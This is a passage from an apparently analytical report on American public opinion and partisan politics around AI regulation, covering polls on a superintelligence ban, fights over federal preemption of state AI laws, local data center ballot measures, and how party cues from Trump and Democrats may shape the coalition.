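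Support falls when a question mentions a drawback, though not always by much. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a press release from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to put safety first even if that slowed development. Many people seem willing to accept a delay for "safety" but are less sure about "government oversight".

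Opponents of a pause most often cite competition with China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep America ahead of countries like China. But in the CBS poll, most people thought America must develop AI faster than China. Many voters apparently want American companies both to slow down and to stay ahead of China, and a poll can show either preference.

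Naming a politician can also change the result. In a May 2026 poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates AI regulation, told Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI before its release, and 77% were in favor (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). This is useful evidence that Republicans would accept testing if Trump proposed it, but weaker evidence that they would want it if Sanders did.

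Democrats may also respond to who backs a bill. Demand Progress (2025) found that 57% of them opposed a bill to stop states from regulating AI. The next question attributed the bill mainly to Trump and some Republicans, and 70% of Democrats wanted their party's leaders to oppose it. Because that question asked what party leaders should do, Trump's name may not account for all of the increase.

### A worked example: the gap on extinction

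In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. To check whether chance could explain this 16-point gap, suppose that 750 people from each party answered and that the pollster had drawn them completely at random. The margin of error on the gap would be

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 750 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 750) ≈ 4.7 points.

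The real margin of error for samples of that size is larger, because pollsters weight their results. If too few young men answer, for example, pollsters count each one who did more heavily, so the result depends more on fewer people. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 378 Republicans in a February poll on other subjects. The published margin for them was 6.4 points, compared with 5.0 under simple random sampling.

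ABC's summary doesn't say how many Democrats and Republicans were polled, but other polls from the same Ipsos panel give a good idea of the margins of error. Several of the ABC questions went to only half the sample, or about 1,270 people. For a June poll of 1,262 people, Ipsos (2026) published margins of 5.3 points for Democrats and 4.9 for Republicans. Those margins apply to answers near 50%. At 40% for Democrats and 24% for Republicans, they shrink to about 5.2 and 4.2 points, and the margin on the gap between the parties is √(5.2² + 4.2²), or about 6.7 points.

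The margin of error would be smaller if everyone answered the question about extinction. A larger June poll by Ipsos (2026), with 4,531 respondents, had margins of error of 2.7 and 2.6 points for the two parties. Adjusted for the ABC poll's 2,545 respondents, they imply a margin of about 4.6 points on the gap between the parties. The parties differ in either case, and the true gap is probably between 9 and 23 points if half the sample answered, and between 11 and 21 if everyone did.

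The results depend a good deal on the question, though. In Public First's poll, 17% of both Harris and Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk brings the shares to 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters, a gap of 9 points. Eichen and colleagues asked in 2025 whether AI would threaten the future of humanity and found a gap of 7 points, with 53% of Republicans believing it would. That is more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll, probably because a threat to humanity's future can mean much less than everyone dying.

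The ABC poll also suggests which of the coalition's arguments appeal most to both parties. Among the risks for which The Pulse of NH gives party figures, economic inequality divided the parties most, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans rating it high. Majorities of both parties, 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, worried about people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Majorities of both also saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Union leaders would therefore do better with Republican audiences by talking about lost jobs than about billionaires' wealth, and most people in both parties already share the religious conservatives' worry about human agency.

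### Whether the gap is widening

Comparing polls from different pollsters is a poor way to measure trends. The partisan gap on the pace of AI was 12 points in YouGov's July poll and 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll. Democrats may have become more alarmed after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, but the polls also used different methods and answer choices. Sampling error is larger for a change between two polls than for the gap in one. If each poll has a margin of 6.7 points on the partisan gap, the gap has to change by more than 9 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

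Questions a pollster has repeated are better evidence. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have risen by less than 7 points among Republicans. The partisan gap has therefore grown since 2023.

Trust in AI companies has also split along party lines. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center (2026). By February 2026, the share had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans.

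Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar change in confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. In 2026, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence. A Republican had replaced a Democrat as president since the previous survey, so the change probably reflects opinions of Trump more than opinions of AI. It still creates a problem for Democrats who want a ban, because a ban would give more power over AI to a government that most of them expect to use it badly.

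The gap between the parties has grown most on the environment. In 2025, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to be highly concerned about AI's environmental effects, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. By September 2026, the gap had roughly doubled, almost entirely because more Democrats had become highly concerned. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from half, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans, according to Associated Press figures reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

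The partisan gap on regulation seems to have been steady during 2026, since Annenberg's figure for February and March and ABC's figure for October differ by only 2 points. There seems to be no repeated question on a pause or a ban with results for each party, so it is impossible to say whether Republicans and Democrats are moving apart on the coalition's demands.

The coalition doesn't lose Republican support if the gap widens because Democrats worry more. Republicans' growing trust in AI companies is a worse sign for the coalition. The Fox and Pew surveys also took place before Trump called the fears a hoax in September 2026, so they can't show whether his voters are adopting his view.

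Neither party has won the public's trust on AI, although Democrats may be gaining. In April, Americans in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll were about equally likely to trust Democrats and Republicans on it. In October, 26% trusted Democrats more and 19% trusted Republicans more, but 49% trusted neither.

### Data centers

Most people in both parties oppose a new data center where they live. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 81% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 58% of Republicans did. By type of area, rural residents were the most opposed, at 78%. They are more likely than city dwellers to get a data center nearby.

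The partisan gap of 23 points is larger than the 14-point gap on a pause in Public First's poll. The gap was even larger in Georgia, where 79% of Democrats but 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centers for AI. Annenberg had found less opposition to local data centers in February and March, when 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed them. Opposition may well have grown since then, but some of the increase could be due to differences between the questions.

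Milder proposals divide the parties less. In the Associated Press poll from September, about 60% of people supported limits on new data centers, regardless of party. A Republican may be willing to restrict where companies build without wanting to stop them from building. One Georgia Republican called data centers "necessary evils" and said she didn't want them to be as common as Dollar General stores.

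Georgians who opposed more data centers mainly cited the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use, none of which is an objection to superintelligence.

### Divisions within the parties

Republicans disagree about Trump's record on AI. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of how he was handling it, compared with 49% of other Republicans. About 6 in 10 Republicans identify with MAGA, so approval across the party was about 68%. Since 54% of Republicans also said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, at least a fifth must hold that view and still approve of Trump's handling of AI. These voters could support new rules without thinking of themselves as opponents of Trump.

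MAGA Republicans were also the strongest supporters of building more data centers nationally, with 53% in favor. Many of Bannon's listeners presumably belong to this group, so he is campaigning against AI companies among the voters most likely to approve of the president's policy.

Young people are more pessimistic about AI than older people but see less urgency in regulating it. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. In a May Fox News survey, 69% of voters under 30 thought it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Young people use AI more than older people, and they may dislike its effects on society but still not want to lose access to it.

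These age groups include people from both parties, and young Americans lean Democratic, so the age differences may partly be party differences. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that opinions of AI differed most by gender and age, while support for more regulation was similar in both parties. But CBS found that opinions weren't closely tied to age or party. Pessimism about AI was more common among people who expected it to take jobs.

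There is little published evidence about religion. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 52% of Catholics had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 53% of Republicans. That gives no sign that Catholics have turned against AI, although a Catholic could like current AI and still want superintelligence banned. The poll's published summary doesn't give separate results for evangelicals or regular churchgoers, which would be the best test of whether Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim speak for their audiences.

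None of these results separates union members from other voters, so none shows whether union members agree with their leaders, who are divided over data centers.

Many people who say they fear AI don't rank it high among their political concerns. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June for the magazine The Argument. The poll found that 27% thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and still ranked other issues higher. The poll was taken before the salience of AI rose sharply in September. Even so, many voters who tell pollsters they want AI restricted may choose a candidate because of grocery prices or immigration.

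## Where left and right have already won together

Voters who care more about grocery prices than about AI can still help block a policy or project, and people from both parties have done this together in two fights related to AI. In 2025 they kept Congress from overriding state AI laws, and in 2026 they restricted or rejected data centers in dozens of communities. Members of the coalition took part in both, but neither was about superintelligence itself.

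### The ten-year bar on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year bar on state laws regulating AI. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, but its provisions have to concern spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the bar to federal money for broadband. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) explains that the bill would have offered $500 million for AI development, but not to states that heavily regulated AI companies. Democrats said the wording would also have let the Commerce Department take back part of the $42.45 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband. If they were right, a state with strict AI laws could have lost far more than its share of the new money.

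Democrats also objected that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones. In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, called this the main argument against blocking state rules: "you can’t preempt something with nothing."

Opponents on the right had other reasons to reject the bar on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to keep a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she hadn't known about the bar when she voted for the House bill, and she opposed it as a violation of states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it, and Steve Bannon campaigned against it as a gift to technology companies. The National Association of Evangelicals wanted states to be able to protect their citizens.

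Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz to shorten the bar on state AI laws to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on copying people's voices and faces. She withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the bar had no chance once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators who wanted preemption lost nothing by voting with the majority and trying again later.

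### Preemption after the Senate vote

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Trump asked Congress to put it in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Democrats opposed this, as did several Republican lawmakers and governors, and in early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said his party would look for another bill to put it in.

On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't override state laws by himself, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld certain leftover broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up a task force for the lawsuits, but the Commerce Department hadn't produced its assessment of which state laws were onerous, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

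Meanwhile, the White House and Republican leaders in the House planned a third attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that they hoped to add preemption to a package of popular bills on children's online safety. That attempt has not produced a law either.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

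Colorado still replaced its law in May with one based on notices to the public, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled. The privacy group says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had its own reasons, but opponents of preemption can evidently win in Congress and still see a state weaken its law.

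The next fight will be over the FRONTIER Act. The version introduced in July would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to preserve stronger state laws, and from January a Democratic House will decide what to do with it.

### Data center moratoriums

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centers in March 2026. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, it would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed "comprehensive AI legislation". That legislation would have to cover electricity bills, the environment, job losses and federal oversight of AI systems. Sanders was thus using the halt in construction to pressure Congress over AI generally. According to TechRadar's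 *Bernie Sanders and AOC want to try and pause US data center* (2026), the sponsors wrote that the bill would stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

Most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium on AI data centers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he refused to help hand the lead in AI to China.

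Some Republicans had their own objections to data centers. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Hawley and other Republicans were worried about electricity rates. A month later Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local governments refuse large data centers. In February 2026 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centers use their own power sources so that households don't pay for them. After the Republicans' midterm losses, Hawley urged the party's senators to pass a moratorium before they gave up their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He and Ocasio-Cortez now want to stop construction, though they haven't agreed on a bill.

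Opponents have had much more success locally. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed requiring public approval of certain tax districts worth more than $10 million, which can help finance data centers. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called the measure the first of its kind. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium, and MultiState, which tracks state legislation, says communities across the country then turned to ballot measures.

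Ohio held the most votes on data centers in November. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 21 measures, all of which went against data centers. In Wilmington, at least 79% of voters voted to reverse each of four decisions to rezone land beside a proposed data center campus. Trump won about three-quarters of the vote in the surrounding county in 2024. Even if Republicans cast only half the votes in the city and everyone else opposed the rezonings, about 58% of Republicans would have had to oppose them.

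Voters also punished officials. Piqua recalled three commissioners, including the mayor, after they approved a Meta data center, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities with ballot*. Urbana recalled its mayor.

### What the published counts include

The two most common totals for the November 3 measures are 33 of 45 and 40 of 41. The first is an unfinished count and doesn't mean that voters defeated 12 restrictions. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* took it from a tracker early the next morning, when opponents of data centers had won 33 contests, were leading in six, and had lost one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The other five places had posted no results. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later reported 44 wins and one loss, apparently from the same tracker.

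The second total comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. In *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, Bonatesta (2026) counted 27 measures against data centers that voters approved and 13 measures in favor that voters rejected. So 40 results went against the industry, but only 27 of them were measures that passed. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the source of the other total, also counts a "no" on a favorable measure as a vote to restrict. Both totals seem to include 21 measures in Ohio, so Redbud's four extra measures are probably in other states.

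The table groups Ballotpedia's 41 measures by what they would have done.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
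| Rezoning or other step toward a data center | 6 | Rejected |
| Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Review requirement in Harwood | 1 | Rejected |

Nine of the 40 results against the industry were only advisory, and many of the binding measures apply only to large facilities or for a short time. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) adds that state law often protects approved projects, and that existing data centers may be able to charge higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors.

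The restrictions have had little effect on the industry overall. Before the November measures could have made much difference, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. But the restrictions can matter a great deal locally. In Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had planned a $2 billion data center, voters banned large data centers, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping From Angry and Organized*.

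### Why blocking is easier than building

Suppose a preemption bill comes before a legislature of 100 members. Twenty oppose it to protect children, 20 to preserve states' powers, and 20 because they distrust AI companies. The bill fails by 60 votes to 40, and none of these groups has to convince another. Now suppose each group writes its own federal AI bill. Each bill starts with 20 votes, and its sponsors have to find 31 more by changing the text without losing existing supporters.

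*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two opponents of broad preemption differed over the federal role at a conference in Washington on December 1. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted states to keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and children's safety online, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. They can oppose the same preemption bill despite this difference, but they would have to settle it before they could write a federal law together.

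The data center fight also brought together people with different reasons. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in Florida, considers building data centers in Black communities an environmental injustice, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, worries about farmland and objects to tax incentives for developers. Gage describes data centers as the fight in which left and right populists together oppose the technology investors. The building trades supported data centers because they wanted the construction work, but data centers still lost at the ballot box.

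Delay helps whoever prefers the current situation. If Congress can't agree on preemption, state laws stay in force, and if a town refuses to rezone a field, the developer can't build there. But opponents of preemption have to defeat every attempt, because Congress only has to pass it once.

These coalitions can also lose allies one at a time. Cruz's compromise would have given Blackburn protection for the laws she cared about most. Roll Call reported that, under Trump's order, his proposal to Congress should exempt state laws on child safety and data center infrastructure. Whether or not Trump intended it, these exemptions would remove two reasons for opposing preemption without giving states any power over how companies develop AI.

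Bannon and Sanders could have opposed preemption together indefinitely without agreeing about China. But if that disagreement delays a ban on superintelligence, the companies can keep working toward superintelligence in the meantime.

The ballot measures offer the coalition some encouragement because many of them created new rules. WOWO reports that nine Ohio communities approved measures modeled on a proposal by Conserve Ohio, a campaign against data centers. Most of the partial bans in Ohio set the threshold at 25 megawatts of power. Critics have questioned the technical basis for such thresholds, according to National Law Review, but voters approved them by wide margins. People can agree more easily on a number that officials can measure than on a definition of superintelligence.

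The closest equivalent in Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence is the pause on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It is also the provision that the coalition's right-wing members are least likely to accept.

### Whether the victories were about superintelligence

Opposition to preemption is weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. A senator who wanted to protect musicians or preserve states' rights could vote to remove the bar without an opinion on whether humans might lose control of AI. The vote did leave states free to regulate AI developers, which safety advocates want. But a state that banned superintelligence on its own couldn't stop a company from building it in another state.

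Voters gave mostly local reasons for opposing data centers. When Davis knocked on doors in Florida, people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Ohioans told WVXU about electricity costs, noise, water use and officials' secrecy. Huffman, one of the winning campaigners, said she doesn't oppose AI in general. When Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence the day after the midterms, Tom's Hardware cautioned that the backlash against data centers was about concerns such as utility prices and noise as well as AI in general.

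In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice of a candidate for Congress. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites the poll as part of the national backlash. The figure combines the two subjects, so it includes people who were thinking only about their electricity bills, and supporters of a ban can't count all 56% as worried about AI. The voters who decided the ballot measures also weren't typical of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones, so the votes tended to take place where opponents had already organized.

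Someone who voted against data centers only because of household bills could accept one if the GRID Act kept those bills from rising, whatever the company trained in it. Another voter might be content if the company built it 50 miles away. Neither change would reduce the danger that safety advocates fear.

Even the caps on data center size could leave room for advanced AI. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts. A 25-megawatt data center, which most of Ohio's partial bans would allow, could then run about 16,700 chips. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the center would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 17 days, enough to train a model that Sanders's bill would pause. Companies want much larger sites for their most powerful models, so similar caps nationwide could still slow them down, even if few people voted for the caps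 with that in mind.

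## Whether party loyalty will divide the coalition

Ohio's data center measures appeared on the ballot without party labels, so a Trump voter could oppose a local project without siding with Democrats. A federal ban on superintelligence doesn't have that advantage. Its best-known sponsor is Bernie Sanders, and the Republican president has called the danger a hoax. Whether Republicans stay in the coalition depends partly on how much voters take their opinions from party leaders. Political scientists have studied this question on older issues.

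### How an issue becomes partisan

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that leads its voters to adopt the leaders' position. John Zaller gave the standard account of how cues work in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A message changes someone's opinion only if they hear and accept it, and people tend to accept messages from politicians they already trust. When the leaders of both parties agree, attentive voters in both parties move in the same direction, but when the leaders disagree, these voters move apart because they know which position belongs to their side. People who ignore politics hardly move in either case.

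Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. At first most leaders supported it, and so did attentive liberals and conservatives. After prominent liberals turned against the war, attentive liberals followed them, while attentive conservatives mostly kept supporting it.

If Trump's voters agree with him about AI, they may have chosen him for his views, or they may have adopted his views because they like him. A single poll can't show which. To separate the two, Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). In the 2000 campaign, for instance, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign rarely switched candidates over the issue, and more often changed their own opinion to match the candidate they already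 preferred. Lenz also found that voters judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy, so a president who dismissed a danger that later became real could still lose support.

*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, describes a slower process, with civil rights as the example. In 1964 a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act, but Barry Goldwater, the Republican nominee for president, voted against it. Activists then moved to the party whose new position they preferred and helped choose its later candidates. Ordinary voters gradually noticed the difference and chose parties accordingly. Carmines and Stimson argued that most issues never divide the parties this way, because the public loses interest first.

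AI seems to be at an early stage of this process. Leaders have started to take sides, but activists haven't divided along party lines. Republicans include both Bannon and the technology investors, and Democrats include both Sanders and the building trades.

### Climate change as a precedent

In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. In 1997, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright reported that by 2008 the figures were 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans. The gap had grown from 4 points to 34, mostly because more Democrats had become convinced. The Republican share then fell to about 30% by 2010, and in 2021 the gap was more than 50 points.

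Political leaders helped start the partisan split over global warming. In the fall of 1997, President Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that strong Democrats had become more convinced that warming was happening, while strong Republicans' views had barely changed.

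Republican leaders don't fully explain the gap, though. It was already wide in 2008, when the party nominated John McCain, who favored limits on emissions. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of news coverage and found more messages from Democratic politicians than skeptical ones from Republicans. They concluded that many Republican voters had probably reacted against the Democrats. If the same thing happened with superintelligence, Sanders could drive Republicans away from a ban even if Trump never mentioned it again.

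Republican politicians who disagreed could then lose their primaries. Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina, who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his in 2010 by more than two to one. He had also voted for the bank bailout, so climate wasn't the only reason, but other Republicans could see the risk.

A ban on superintelligence has one advantage over climate policy because it would cause most Republican voters no loss they would notice soon. The exceptions are those who build data centers or own shares in AI companies. Limits on emissions, by contrast, threatened coal and oil jobs in many Republican areas and could raise the price of gasoline.

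### Experiments on AI and party

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly attaches party labels to AI policies. The closest is *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Each respondent read about one hypothetical congressional candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. The candidate was a Democrat or a Republican who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state AI laws, or speed up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate, which let the researchers compare reactions to each combination of party and position.

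Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates with voters of both parties in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024. But in the states where he did worst, Republican voters favored Republican candidates who supported it.

Trump supports preemption, so Republicans in the states most loyal to him were rejecting his position. They may have cared more about their own states' laws than about his opinion, or they may not have known his opinion. Either way, party loyalty hadn't determined their view. But Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people's predictions of their own votes are unreliable, and none of the positions they tested was about superintelligence.

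Arguments about AI don't seem to polarize people when they aren't tied to a party. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an imaginary politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who already liked the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and people who disliked it reacted more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought opinions closer together.

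About 43% of the experiment's participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did, so movement organizers can't assume that people who express support will act on it. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Its statements were about jobs and growth, and people might react differently to warnings of extinction.

Other research finds more division. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that beliefs about who gains and loses from AI already followed party lines. *Support for AI Development* (2024) tracked American opinion and found that Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, a month after their party won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The paper suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in charge. If so, a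 Democratic president in 2029 could make Republicans warier of AI.

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about some AI companies than others. In a reputation survey that Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards from its technology. A fight with the president evidently doesn't always divide the public by party, although Trump's most personal attacks on Anthropic came later.

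### Trump's "hoax" and the Democrats' ban

On September 14, 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump wrote six posts about AI. He called fears that it would destroy humanity a hoax, and in one post he said the hoax was "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam", according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The same day, he called Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

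These posts were a very clear party cue. A Republican who had never thought about superintelligence could learn from them which side the president was on, and that the other side included Democrats and climate activists. David Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

Other Republican leaders were a little more careful. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson took Trump to mean that people would not all die within ten years. A Republican could accept that interpretation and still vote for safety testing. Vice President JD Vance also rejected tighter government controls, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*.

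There is little sign so far that Republican voters have followed Trump. A little over half of them wanted more regulation both in early 2026 and in October, a month after his posts. But the two polls asked different questions, and a month is a short time for opinions to change. Voters could also agree with Trump's denial of a catastrophe and still want more rules for chatbots. No comparable before-and-after figures exist for a ban on superintelligence, where his cue should matter most.

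Democrats are also making the ban look partisan. After the midterms Yassamin Ansari, who introduced the bill with Sanders and Greg Casar, wrote that a pause and a ban should be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1", according to The Standard. This is a sensible way to persuade her own party, which will control what comes to a vote, but it presents the ban to Republicans as a Democratic project.

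Her party's leaders haven't gone nearly as far. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee chairs have been lobbying against one because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. If Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, made the ban a party priority, it would have a better chance of passing the House but probably fewer Republican supporters.

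A cue from Trump would help the coalition most. Lenz's findings suggest that if he changed his mind, many of his voters would too.

### Republicans who kept their distance

Republican candidates had good reason not to repeat Trump's line. In Politico's May poll, only 13% of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted strict rules or broad principles. Trump's posts badly complicated his party's efforts to appear concerned about AI, according to the episode description for *Transcript* (Sargent, 2026), from Sargent's New Republic podcast.

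Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and a Senate candidate, also changed his position. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that both men lost. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called his pause one "in name only", and the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits.

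Abbott's reversal is evidence that a prominent Republican will defy the president's position when voters are angry enough, at least about data centers. But his defeat won't encourage other Republicans to switch late in a campaign.

Most of the national populists in the coalition have kept their position. Bannon appeared alongside Sanders the day after Trump's posts, so anyone who follows both Trump and Bannon got contradictory cues. Zaller's theory would predict a smaller shift among Republicans than if their leaders had all agreed.

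### What the midterms revealed about AI

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their vote, with 23% calling them "crucial" and 33% a "major" factor. Two-thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

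Voters can care about an issue without changing their votes over it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans. The economy, gasoline prices, corruption and the state of democracy were bigger concerns nationally, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. What voters told pollsters is hard to reconcile with the view of Aidan Yao, an investment strategist quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

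Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By Gage's count, those focused on AI spent $72.3 million. Of this, $27.9 million came from industry-backed groups that want light regulation, and $44.4 million came from groups that want stricter rules because they fear catastrophe or oppose the industry's power.

| Network | Main aim | Record |
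|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, many in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Making AI industry money toxic | All 11 of their targets lost |

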